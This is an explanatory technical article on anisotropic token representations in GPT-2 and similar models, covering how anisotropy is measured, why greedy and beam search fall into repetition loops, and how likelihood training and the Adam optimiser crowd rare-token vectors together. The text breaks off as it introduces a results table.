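# Anisotropic token representations in language models and contrastive training against repetition

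## Token representations, next-word prediction and repetition loops

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. The network represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. In some models, the arrows for quite different tokens point in almost the same direction. Researchers call such representations anisotropic, and their standard example is GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019.

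GPT-2 also tends to repeat itself. If a program always picks the continuation that the model rates most probable, the text often ends up repeating one phrase. Su, Lan and colleagues (2022) argued in *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* that anisotropic representations are an underlying reason for this repetition. They proposed a training method, SimCTG, that pushes the representations of different tokens apart, and a rule for choosing words, contrastive search, that penalizes tokens too similar to the text so far.

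### From a token to a probability

GPT-2 is a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives its computation in a few lines of pseudocode. The model first splits the text into tokens. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues), which introduced GPT-2, reports a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Common words are single tokens, and rarer ones are split into pieces. For each token, the model looks up a vector in a table called the embedding matrix and adds a second vector that marks the token's position in the text. The vectors have 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2 and 1,600 in the largest.

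The vectors then pass through the model's layers, 12 in the smallest model and 48 in the largest. In each layer, a mechanism called attention compares the token's vector with those of the tokens before it and collects information from them, giving more weight to better matches. A small feed-forward network then transforms the result at each position separately. Each step adds its output to the existing vector, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) call the running total the residual stream in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The vector for "bank" thus starts out the same in every sentence, apart from the position marker, and then takes in information from earlier words such as "river" or "loan". The vector at any given layer is the token's hidden state, or token representation.

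After the last layer, the model normalises each hidden state. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by one learned number and adds another. (Many later models, including Llama 2, use a variant, RMSNorm, that skips the subtraction.) Before the learned rescaling, every vector has the same length, the square root of its number of entries, so hidden states differ only in direction. The output of this step is the final-layer representation, h.

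To predict the next token the model needs one more table, the unembedding matrix, which holds a vector w_v for each token v in the vocabulary. The score of v is the dot product w_v · h: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(w_v · h) / Σ_u exp(w_u · h)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of only three tokens and scores of 3, 2 and 0, the probabilities would be about 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the last step of present-day models with the same equation.

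The preceding text affects the model's next-token prediction only through the final-layer representation h, so two positions in a text with the same h have the same prediction.

### Maximum likelihood training and perplexity

Standard training, or maximum likelihood training, adjusts the network's parameters so that each token that actually comes next in the training text gets a higher probability. For a text of n tokens, training tries to make this loss as small as possible:

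L_MLE = −(1/n) Σ_i log p(x_i | x_1 … x_{i−1})

Suppose a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 1.39. Raising e to that power gives a perplexity of 4, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity on human text is better. Radford and colleagues measured a perplexity of 37.50 for the smallest GPT-2 on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and 17.48 for the largest.

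The loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not directly constrain where the hidden states lie. If they crowd together, this is a by-product of training or of the network's design.

### Decoding: how a program picks the words

A trained model outputs only probabilities for the next token. A separate procedure, called the decoding method, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

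Greedy search takes the most probable token at each step. Beam search, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines it, keeps the K best partial texts, extends all of them, and retains the K extensions with the highest accumulated probability. It can therefore find more probable text than greedy search. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and token B has 0.4, while the best follow-up to A has probability 0.3 and the best follow-up to B has 0.9. Greedy search picks A and ends with a pair of probability 0.18. Beam search with K = 2 also keeps B and finds a pair of probability 0.36. Both methods search for probable text, and both give the same output every time for the same prompt.

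Sampling draws the next token at random according to the predicted probabilities. Drawing from the full vocabulary is risky because tens of thousands of improbable tokens together create a real chance of picking a bad one. The simplest safeguard is temperature, which divides all scores by a number t before the softmax. Values of t below 1 shift probability toward the more likely tokens, and as t approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy search.

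Another safeguard is to exclude improbable tokens from sampling. Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018), in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, generated stories with top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most probable tokens (they used k = 10), because beam search produced common phrases and repetitive text. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, objected that no fixed k suits every context, since hundreds of nouns may fit in one place and only one word in another. They proposed nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, which draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. For example, if five tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.15, 0.06 and 0.04, top-k sampling with k = 2 keeps the first two and rescales their probabilities to 0.67 and 0.33. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 keeps the first three and rescales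 them to about 0.56, 0.28 and 0.17.

Beam search was long the usual choice for machine translation, where the source sentence tightly constrains the output. Sampling is now more common for open-ended text.

### Loops under likelihood-maximising decoding

Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search with K = 32 began plausibly, with a study in a scientific journal and the name of a Mexican university. Then it fell into a repetition loop, producing "Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México/Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México/" over and over until the sample ended. The literature often calls this "degeneration", though Holtzman and colleagues also use that word for bland and incoherent text.

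To find out how common loops were, they generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens from the openings of web documents. A passage counted as repetitive if it ended with a phrase of two or more tokens that repeated at least three times. They also computed the model's perplexity on each kind of text.

| Text | Repetitive passages (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.28 | 12.38 |
| Greedy search | 73.66 | 1.50 |
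| Beam search, K = 16 | 28.94 | 1.48 |
| Top-k, k = 40, t = 0.7 | 8.86 | 3.48 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78 | 6.88 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0.36 | 13.13 |
| Sampling from the full vocabulary | 0.22 | 22.73 |

The figure for beam search looks better than it should because wider beams produce shorter texts, which have less room for repetition loops. On the unicorn prompt, the model stopped generating immediately with a beam width of 64 or more.

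The perplexities show that the model assigns human text a far lower probability than the loops, so a more thorough search than beam search would not lead back to human-like writing. Holtzman and colleagues also found that each time a phrase recurs, the model gives it a higher probability of recurring again. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones. They conjectured that natural text is never the most predictable text because people avoid stating the obvious. They also doubted that larger models with the same training loss would solve the problem.

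Larger models have looped less, but they still loop. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested open reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, on competition mathematics. They counted a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of responses and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. Several ordinary instruction-tuned models looped little. Recent work also still finds more repetition with greedy decoding than with sampling. In *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), one large model's repetition rate was 26.6% under greedy search and 5.9% under sampling. Replacing two tokens near the start of the loops lowered those rates to 10.8% and 0.7%.

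### Measuring repetition and likeness to human text

Work on SimCTG mostly uses a different count. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and rep-n is the percentage of duplicates among a text's n-grams:

rep-n = 100 × (1 − unique n-grams / total n-grams)

If each word is one token, "the cat saw the cat" has four 2-grams: "the cat", "cat saw", "saw the" and "the cat". Three of the four are distinct, so rep-2 is 25. No 3-gram or 4-gram occurs twice, so rep-3 and rep-4 are 0.

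Diversity is the product of (1 − rep-n/100) for n = 2, 3 and 4. The cat sentence scores 0.75 × 1 × 1 = 0.75. Su and colleagues further trained the smallest GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles with maximum likelihood, then used it to generate 128-token continuations of Wikipedia passages. Beam search had a rep-2 of 71.94 and a diversity of 0.03, compared with 3.92 and 0.95 for the human continuations. Neither metric measures whether the text makes sense, so a random string of words would score very well on both.

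MAUVE tries to capture more. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, start from two ways in which a model can miss the human distribution of texts: it can produce texts that people would hardly ever write, such as loops, and it can fail to produce texts that people do write. To estimate both, they

- convert many human and many generated texts into vectors with a separate language model,
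- sort all the vectors into clusters, and
- compare how often human and generated texts fall into each cluster.

The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. It becomes infinite when one distribution gives zero probability to something the other contains, so MAUVE measures each distribution against a mixture of the two. Varying the mixture's proportions traces out a curve, and the MAUVE score is the area under it. Scores range from 0 to 1, and higher means closer to human text. In the Wikipedia test, greedy and beam search both scored 0.03, and nucleus sampling scored 0.90.

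Perplexity needs care when the text comes from a machine. On generated text the best value is the one that human text gets, since a very low perplexity is the mark of a loop and a very high one suggests words that hardly follow from the prompt. Su and colleagues call this quantity gen-ppl. They report 24.01 for the human continuations, 7.32 for greedy search and 49.71 for nucleus sampling. (Their printed formula lacks a minus sign, but the values are perplexities in the usual sense.)

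### Cosine similarity and the argument from crowding

Researchers compare the directions of two vectors by their cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of the lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and a length of 5 each, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling the length of either vector doesn't change their similarity.

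A set of representations is isotropic if the vectors spread evenly over all directions. It is anisotropic if they crowd into a few.

Su and colleagues found cosine similarities above 0.95 between the representations of tokens within a sentence in GPT-2's output layer. They argued that this closeness can naturally lead the model to produce the same tokens at different steps. This follows exactly from the softmax equation if the vectors are identical. The argument is much less secure if they are merely similar, because the small difference between them may still decide which token gets the highest score. In *MIXCE*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) saw no agreement on what causes degeneration. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) treats it as still open whether repetition comes from repetitive training text or from mechanisms inside the trained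 network. The proposal of Su and colleagues therefore leaves open why the vectors crowd together, whether training can spread them out, and whether spreading them out stops the repetition.

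## How anisotropy is measured, and what was found in GPT-2

Most studies measure anisotropy by averaging cosine similarities between token representations. Others measure how the representations' variance is distributed across directions. The two approaches can give opposite results for the same vectors, so a claim that a model is anisotropic means little without knowing which measure was used.

### Average cosine similarity

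Corpus-level similarity takes n token representations from many texts and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs:

S = 1/(n² − n) × Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} cos(h_i, h_j)

Vectors that spread evenly over all directions average about 0. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) describes this as the most common way to measure isotropy.

A million tokens form about 500 billion pairs, too many to compare one by one. Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found a way around the pairs. Divide each vector by its length to get a unit vector û_i, and add up the unit vectors. The dot product of this sum with itself contains every pair twice, plus each vector paired with itself, which contributes exactly 1. Subtracting those n ones leaves the pairs:

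S = (|Σ_i û_i|² − n) / (n² − n)

Take the unit vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Their sum is (1.6, 1.8), with a squared length of 5.8, so S = (5.8 − 3)/6 ≈ 0.47. The three cosines are 0, 0.6 and 0.8, which also average about 0.47. With this shortcut, Machina and Mercer could work with a corpus of 425 million sentences. The formula also shows that, for large n, S is practically the squared length of the average unit vector, and no other property of the set of vectors affects it.

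Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, drew 250,000 pairs and got much lower cosine similarities than earlier studies, which had used about 1,000. They attributed the difference to noise in the smaller samples, but noise can hardly explain a large gap. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the average over 1,000 random pairs has a standard error of at most about 0.03.

Within-sequence similarity applies the same formula to the tokens of a single text. Su and Collier (2022), in *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation*, average it over many texts and define a model's isotropy as 1 minus the result. The tokens of a text share a topic and a context, so they may resemble each other even in a model whose representations are spread out overall. A high within-sequence figure therefore does not establish a high corpus-level one. A low figure does rule out a high corpus-level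 one, because for texts of equal length, average within-sequence similarity is at least as high as the similarity between texts, apart from a correction of about one over the text length.

### Drift, or a single coordinate

Suppose every representation is the sum of a fixed vector m, the drift, and random noise whose d entries each have mean 0 and variance σ². The dot product of two such vectors is on average |m|², because the noise cancels out. The squared length of each is on average |m|² + dσ². In hundreds of dimensions the lengths hardly vary, so the expected cosine is approximately

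|m|² / (|m|² + dσ²)

Suppose token vectors have 768 dimensions, as in the smallest GPT-2, and each is the sum of a shared vector m and random noise with standard deviation σ = 1 in every coordinate. If m has length 50 and is spread evenly over the coordinates, it shifts each one by about 1.8, up in some and down in others. The average cosine between two vectors is then 2,500/3,268, or about 0.77. The noise is equally strong in all directions, so subtracting m lowers the average to 0.

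The same length can instead be concentrated in one coordinate, fixed at 50 in every vector, while the other 767 are noise with variance 1. The average cosine is 2,500/3,267, again about 0.77, but it drops to about 0 when that coordinate is removed. Removing one coordinate from the first cloud would barely change the average cosine. Real outlier coordinates also vary from token to token, but the arithmetic is similar.

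Mean-centring subtracts the average vector from every vector. If similarity then falls to 0, it came from a shared component. Checking whether that component sits in a few coordinates requires dropping the largest ones and measuring again.

*Stable Anisotropic Regularization* and Rudman and colleagues both treat the average cosine similarity of any centred cloud as 0. This holds for symmetric clouds but not for lopsided ones. For example, nine points at −1 on a line and one at 9 have a mean of 0, but 72 of the 90 ordered pairs have a cosine of 1 and the other 18 have −1, so the average is 0.6. When one vector is extreme, centring can therefore make the others more similar to each other.

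### The partition-function score

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, built another measure on a function that Sanjeev Arora and colleagues had introduced for word vectors. For a direction c of length 1, it adds up the exponentials of the vectors' dot products with c:

Z(c) = Σ_v exp(c · w_v)

If the vectors are isotropic, Z is nearly the same in every direction. The score I(W) compares its extremes:

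I(W) = min Z(c) / max Z(c)

A score of 1 means isotropic, and a score near 0 means that the vectors are concentrated in some directions far more than others. Expanding the exponential shows two causes of a low score. The first term that depends on c involves the sum of all vectors, which is drift, and the next involves how unevenly the cloud extends in different directions. Centring can separate these two effects. Mu and Viswanath tested the score on word2vec and GloVe, two older sets of embeddings with one vector per word. GloVe's score rose from 0.065 to 0.6 after they subtracted the mean and removed the two directions of greatest variance.

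Nobody can check every direction c, so researchers try only the eigenvectors of WᵀW, the axes along which the uncentred cloud extends most, next most, and so on. This makes the score unreliable. Marbut, McKinney-Bock and Wheeler (2022) pointed out in *Reliable Measures of Spread in High Dimensional Latent Spaces* that an eigenvector has no preferred sign, but Z(c) and Z(−c) differ. For example, the vectors (2, 0), (2, 0) and (−1, 0) all lie on one line and are as anisotropic as vectors can be, yet I(W) is 0.20 if the eigenvector along that line points right and 0.996 if it points left.

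The score also depends on the vectors' scale, because of the exponential. The pair (1, 0) and (−1, 0) scores 0.65, while the same pair enlarged tenfold, (10, 0) and (−10, 0), scores 0.00009.

Marbut and colleagues computed average cosine and I(W) for synthetic clouds whose shape they knew. In 100 dimensions they found:

| Cloud | Average cosine | I(W) |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly filled sphere | 0.0007 | 0.9988 |
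| Cone | 0.5119 | 0.9944 |
| Clusters placed symmetrically around the origin | 0.0007 | 0.9822 |
| Clusters placed asymmetrically | 0.0012 | 0.8326 |

The cone shows up clearly in the cosine column but barely in the other column. The symmetric clusters leave much of the space empty, but their average cosine is the same as that of the full sphere.

### IsoScore

Rudman and colleagues define isotropy by variance alone: a cloud is isotropic if it varies equally in all directions around its own centre. Their measure, IsoScore, starts with principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the cloud varies most, second most, and so on. This gives d variances λ_1 … λ_d. The method rescales this list, measures its distance from a list of equal values, and converts the distance to a number between 0 and 1. The algebra simplifies to

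IsoScore = (K − 1)/(d − 1), where K = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

K is an effective number of dimensions. If k directions have equal variance and the others have none, K equals k. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give K = 36/18 = 2 and an IsoScore of 0.5.

The two clouds with an average cosine of 0.77 have IsoScores of 1 and 0.999. Conversely, a cloud can have an average cosine of 0 and an IsoScore of 0.0002. This happens when one coordinate varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 100 and the other 767 have a standard deviation of 1, because positive and negative values cancel in the average cosine.

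To support IsoScore, Rudman and colleagues listed six properties that an isotropy score should have, such as not changing when the cloud moves or rotates. IsoScore has all six, average cosine has one and I(W) has two. However, the list follows from their definition of isotropy. Someone who cares about directions as seen from the origin would not want a score that ignores drift. Drift directly affects contrastive search, which compares tokens by cosine similarity.

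IsoScore also needs many vectors, so it is of little use for a single short text. Even when the underlying distribution is perfectly isotropic, some directions vary more than others in a finite sample by chance, and N vectors give K of roughly d/(1 + d/N). With 1,000 tokens in 768 dimensions, the score would be about 0.57 instead of 1.

In *Compression Hacking*, Zang, Ning and colleagues (2025) define anisotropy as the largest variance in any direction divided by the smallest. A single direction with almost no variance can make this ratio huge, though it would barely affect IsoScore. They also add a small constant to every variance to keep the smallest above zero, so if the cloud has no variance in some direction, the ratio depends on that constant.

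### GPT-2 beside ELMo and BERT

The most often cited evidence for anisotropy in language models comes from *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019). The paper compared the smallest GPT-2 with ELMo, an older recurrent network that reads text in both directions, and BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words using the text on both sides.

Ethayarajh used sentences from the SemEval Semantic Textual Similarity tasks of 2012 to 2016, in which the same words recur in different contexts. Ethayarajh kept words that appeared in at least five different contexts, sampled 1,000 word representations at random, and computed their average cosine similarity at each layer. Layer 0 was the input layer, where context has not yet affected a word's representation.

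The average cosine similarity between randomly sampled words was above 0 in every layer of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 except ELMo's input layer, which builds vectors from a word's characters alone. In GPT-2 the average was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then climbed steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. BERT and ELMo also tended to become more anisotropic in higher layers, with exceptions. For example, BERT's second-to-last layer was much more anisotropic than its last. Ethayarajh suggested that anisotropy might be inherent to the way models take in context, or at least a by-product of it. Machina and Mercer later found transformers that contradict the claim that it is inherent.

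GPT-2 is also anisotropic by other measures, and drift is not its only problem. In *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)*, Bihani and Rayz (2021) found that ten principal components accounted for up to 97% of the variance in GPT-2's representations, and in layers 3 to 8 most of this lay in the first component. For BERT, ten components accounted for only 17 to 24%. Rudman and colleagues ran GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and found that entries in its mean vector ranged from −32 to 198, and that its representations varied effectively in about one dimension. Their IsoScore did not fall significantly from lower to higher layers in GPT-2 or the other models they tested, so the rise in anisotropy toward the upper layers that Ethayarajh saw reflects cosine similarity and drift.

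Bihani and Rayz also found a real example of the symmetric clusters in the table above. The representations of ELECTRA, a relative of BERT, formed dense but separate groups, and random pairs of words had low average similarity.

### Why context still shows

If any two tokens in GPT-2's last layer have a cosine of almost 1, it is not obvious how the model can tell contexts apart. Ethayarajh approached this by treating the similarity of random words as a baseline. If random words have a similarity of 0.99, then a word whose occurrences have a similarity of 0.95 is in fact changing a lot from one context to the next. Ethayarajh therefore computed three quantities for each layer and subtracted a baseline from each:

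- self-similarity, the average cosine between occurrences of the same word in different sentences;
- intra-sentence similarity, the average cosine between the words of a sentence and their mean vector;
- the share of the variance in a word's representations that one fixed vector could explain.

(Su and Collier also use the term "self-similarity", but they mean the similarity of different tokens within one text.)

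After the adjustment, self-similarity fell toward the upper layers in all three models, so the vectors there depended more on context. The vectors of words such as "the" and "of" varied most, though these words have few meanings, which suggests that the variety of contexts a word appears in affects its vectors more than its number of meanings does. On average, a fixed vector explained less than 5% of the variance in a word's representations. In ELMo and BERT, words in the same sentence were more alike than random words, with intra-sentence similarity higher by over 0.20 in all but one layer. In GPT-2, they were no more alike than random words in most layers. The GPT-2 result is stronger than it looks, because intra-sentence similarity compares each word's vector with the sentence mean, which includes that vector. Even ten perpendicular vectors of equal length would have an intra-sentence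 similarity of 0.32.

Subtracting a baseline from self-similarity works badly when the baseline is close to 1. Suppose each vector has a squared length of 10,000, made up of three perpendicular parts: 9,900 from a drift shared by all words, 60 from the identity of the word, and 40 from the context. Random words then have a similarity of 0.99, and occurrences of the same word have a similarity of 0.996. The adjusted self-similarity is the difference, 0.006, which suggests almost total dependence on context. Subtracting the mean vector first gives occurrences of the same word a similarity of 0.6, because word identity accounts for 60% of the variation. Ethayarajh described GPT-2's last layer as almost maximally context-specific, but with a baseline near 1, the adjusted figure had to be near 0 however much the vectors depended on context.

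The same split explains how a model can predict well from vectors that nearly coincide. Write m for the mean of the final-layer representations. The score of token v is

w_v · h = w_v · m + w_v · (h − m)

The first term is the same in every context, so it acts as a fixed bonus or penalty for each token. Only the second term depends on the text. A large m raises all the cosines without removing any information from h − m.

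### Clusters that are isotropic inside

In *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) accepted that the cloud of contextual embeddings is anisotropic as a whole. But they identified isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces within it, and argued that the embeddings are isotropic at this local level.

Whether this holds for GPT-2 depends on the measure. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, sorted representations into clusters, subtracted each cluster's mean, and computed the isotropy score I(W). With 20 clusters, BERT's score rose from 0.00005 to 0.26, and that of RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, rose from 0.000003 to 0.60. GPT-2's score rose from 5 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴ to only 4 × 10⁻⁴⁷. Subtracting a single mean from all GPT-2 representations, without clustering, lowered the score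 from its starting value to 2 × 10⁻²²⁰.

Figures that small are largely due to the exponential, since a single vector that extends a few hundred units in one direction can produce them. Still, Rajaee and Pilehvar's plot of the centred GPT-2 clusters shows the points spread along a line. They suggested that Cai and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they used cosine similarity, which averages near 0 for points along a centred line.

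In *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024) stress that clustering is incompatible with isotropy of the whole space. For example, two perfectly round clusters with unit variance in 768 dimensions, centred at 10 and −10 along one coordinate, each have an IsoScore of 1, but together they score 0.09. A low score for a whole model may therefore reflect the grouping of tokens rather than a defect.

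### Choices that can reverse a verdict

The choice of layer matters most. GPT-2 would look moderately anisotropic at layer 5 and extremely anisotropic at layer 12, while some larger Pythia models show the opposite pattern, with high similarity in the middle layers and low similarity at the end. Averaging over layers hides these differences. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) defines isotropy by the partition function but computes average cosine similarity and reports the mean over eight layers. A model with a similarity of 0.1 in seven layers and 0.9 in the last would score 0.2.

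At the top of the network, the measured cosine depends on whether the vectors are taken before or after the final normalisation. Machina and Mercer count this step as a separate layer, while other studies often don't report which vector they used. The learned multiplication in this step can remove similarity. If it shrinks the coordinate fixed at 50 to 5 and leaves the others alone, the average cosine drops from 0.77 to 0.03. The learned vector added afterwards is the same for every token, so it is pure drift and can create similarity. An unembedding matrix with the inverse scaling would undo the multiplication exactly, so two models can make identical predictions and have very different cosines.

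The first token in a text can distort measurements of anisotropy, because in GPT-2's middle layers its vector is many times longer than the others, with most of its length in a few outlier coordinates. Suppose that the first of 100 tokens has a value of 3,000 in one coordinate, while the other 99 consist of noise with mean 0 and unit variance in each of 768 coordinates. Before centring, the 99 have an average cosine of about 0. The first token raises the mean of its outlier coordinate to about 30, so centring moves the others to about −30 there, and their average cosine becomes about 0.54. Leaving out the first token before computing the mean avoids this.

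Including the first token can also lower a similarity score, especially for short texts. If all the other tokens have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with each other and 0 with the first, the average is 0.76 for a 10-token text and 0.93 for a 100-token text. Su and colleagues compared tokens within one sentence, whereas Ethayarajh compared words from different contexts. The two comparisons agree for GPT-2, but a model like ELMo, which represents words in the same sentence similarly, would look more anisotropic when compared within sentences.

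Researchers have set different thresholds for anisotropy. In 768 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of 0, and Ethayarajh counted any average clearly above 0 as anisotropy. Su and Collier called a model clearly anisotropic if its isotropy was 0.25 or less, meaning a within-sequence similarity of at least 0.75, and described models above 0.50 as isotropic. By that standard, only the two smaller GPT-2 models were anisotropic. But a model with a within-sequence similarity just under 0.5 still counts as isotropic, even though in the drift example an average cosine of 0.5 means that half of every vector's squared length comes from a component shared by all tokens.

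## How the training loss and rare tokens can push representations together

Several research groups have argued that maximum likelihood training crowds representations together, mainly through rare tokens, even though its loss does not directly reward this. At every position in the training text, the loss moves the unembedding vector of the correct token towards the final-layer representation h and moves the vectors of all other tokens away from it. A rare token is hardly ever the correct one, so nearly all updates to its vector push it away from the representations.

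### One update in numbers

If the correct next token is t, the loss at that position is −log p(t) = −w_t · h + log Σ_u exp(w_u · h). Differentiating with respect to a token's unembedding vector gives

∂L/∂w_t = −(1 − p(t)) h for the correct token

∂L/∂w_v = p(v) h for every other token v

Gradient descent moves each token's vector against its gradient, so with learning rate η it adds η(1 − p(t))h to the correct token's vector and subtracts ηp(v)h from the vector of every other token v. The other tokens' probabilities sum to 1 − p(t), so the total subtracted equals the amount added.

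In a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, whose vectors all start at (0, 0), each token has probability 1/3. In the first context, the representation h is (2, 1), A is correct, and the learning rate η is 0.3. A's vector moves by 0.3 × 2/3 × (2, 1) = (0.4, 0.2), and the vectors of B and C each move by (−0.2, −0.1). In the next context, h = (2, −1) and B is correct. The probabilities of A, B and C are now 0.55, 0.22 and 0.22. After the second update, A is at (0.07, 0.37), B at (0.27, −0.33) and C at (−0.33, −0.03). A and B have moved apart because they were correct in different contexts. C was never correct, and its vector points almost exactly opposite the average representation, (2, 0). A fourth token that was never correct would have ended up in the same place as C.

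The size of the vocabulary determines how rare a token must be for this to happen. At the start of training, GPT-2's 50,257 tokens have roughly equal probabilities, so each pull has almost full strength and each push is about 1/50,257 as strong. A token that occurs once in 50,257 positions therefore gets about as much pull as push. Rarer tokens move away from the average representation overall, and more common ones move towards it. Token frequencies are so skewed that most of the vocabulary occurs less than once in 50,257 positions.

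### A token that never appears

Gao, He and colleagues (2019) first described the crowding of these vectors in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*. They trained a transformer to translate between English and German and found that its word vectors lay in a narrow cone, with positive cosine similarity between almost every pair. By contrast, the vectors of word2vec and the output vectors of a network that classifies handwritten digits spread around the origin.

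To explain the cone, they considered a token r that never occurs in the training text and held everything else in the model fixed. Its vector then affects the loss only through

(1/M) Σ_i log(exp(h_i · w_r) + C_i)

where M is the number of positions and C_i is the sum of exponentials for the other tokens. Lowering any of the scores h_i · w_r lowers the loss. Gao and colleagues call v a uniformly negative direction if h_i · v < 0 for every i. If such a direction exists, the loss keeps falling as w_r moves along it, and the best w_r is infinitely long. They proved that one exists exactly when the convex hull of the representations (the smallest convex region that contains them all) leaves out the origin. For the representations (2, 1) and (2, −1), the direction (−1, 0) is uniformly negative. With (−2, 0) added, the hull contains the origin and no direction qualifies.

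The final normalisation almost guarantees that such a direction exists. Because it subtracts the mean, the entries of each vector sum to 0 before the learned rescaling, which multiplies by a vector g and adds a vector b. Every final-layer representation therefore satisfies

Σ_j h_j / g_j = Σ_j b_j / g_j

The right-hand side is the same for every token in every text, and nothing in ordinary training holds it at 0. Whenever it is not 0, the vector with entries 1/g_j, with its sign flipped if necessary, is a uniformly negative direction.

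This condition is easy to meet but guarantees very little. Suppose that in 768 dimensions every entry of g is 1 and every entry of b is 0.01. The sum is 7.68, so a uniformly negative direction exists. But the representations have length about 27.7 and their shared component has length 0.28, which raises their average cosine similarity by only about 0.0001. Machina and Mercer made the general point that the shared component sets a lower bound on the average cosine similarity, and that this bound is negligible when b is small relative to g, as it is in the larger Pythia models. The proof also depends on subtracting the mean, so it does not cover models that end with RMSNorm.

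Nor does a uniformly negative direction force rare tokens together. If all representations point nearly the same way, almost half of all directions are uniformly negative, and rare tokens could spread out over them. What brings them together is a limit on their length, such as an L2 penalty, which adds (α/2)|w_r|² to the loss. Setting the gradient to zero then gives

w_r = −(1/α) × (1/M) Σ_i p_i(r) h_i

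The best unembedding vector for a token r that never occurs points opposite the weighted average of the representations, where the weight at each position i is the probability p_i(r) that the model gives r there. With the representations fixed and the penalty applied to every token, the loss is convex in the unembedding vectors and has a single optimum. Swapping the vectors of two tokens that never occur doesn't change the loss, so the two vectors must be identical at that optimum.

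Gao and colleagues extended the result to tokens that do occur, but rarely. They split the training text into sentences without the token and a small share ε of sentences with it. They showed that the squared distance between the token's best vector and the best vector for the first part alone is at most

4εB / (α − ε(α + β))

provided that ε < α/(α + β). Here α is the minimum curvature of the loss on the sentences without the token, β limits how non-convex the loss on the other sentences can be, and B limits that loss's size. Two rare tokens share almost all the sentences that contain neither, so their best vectors should lie close together. The bound is only useful when ε is much smaller than α, however. The softmax contributes curvature in proportion to p(r)(1 − p(r)), which is close to 0 for a rare token, so α comes almost entirely from the L2 penalty. With a weak penalty, the theorem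 covers only extremely rare tokens.

### The common enemy effect and the optimiser

Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021), in *Too Much in Common*, studied individual updates instead of the optimum. At each position, the update moves the embeddings of all the incorrect tokens in the direction −h, where h is the hidden state. They called this the common enemy effect. The paper attributes the anisotropy of the embeddings to a shift of the mean embedding away from the origin. With the mean subtracted, the embeddings were almost perfectly isotropic.

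*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) shows that the effect cannot cause such a shift by itself. The pushes and the pull cancel out, so plain gradient descent leaves the mean of the unembedding vectors unchanged. In the example above, the vectors of A, B and C still sum to (0, 0) after both updates. Adding momentum, which averages recent gradients, doesn't change this.

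Language models usually train with a different optimiser, Adam, which divides each parameter's update by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. On Adam's first step, every parameter moves by almost exactly η, whatever the size of its gradient. In the first context of the example, A would move by (0.3, 0.3) and B and C by (−0.3, −0.3), so the mean would move by (−0.1, −0.1). With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, nearly all would move away from h by the same full step.

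The imbalance persists later in training. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that the running average for a token is roughly proportional to the token's frequency. The same gradient therefore moves a token about 100 times as far if the token is 10,000 times rarer.

To test this, they changed Adam for the embedding matrix only, replacing each token's running average with the average over the vocabulary. This gives all tokens the same effective learning rate, and pushes and pulls balance again. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch with standard and modified Adam, three times each. The table gives the results for the 125-million-parameter model. I(W) is the partition-function score.

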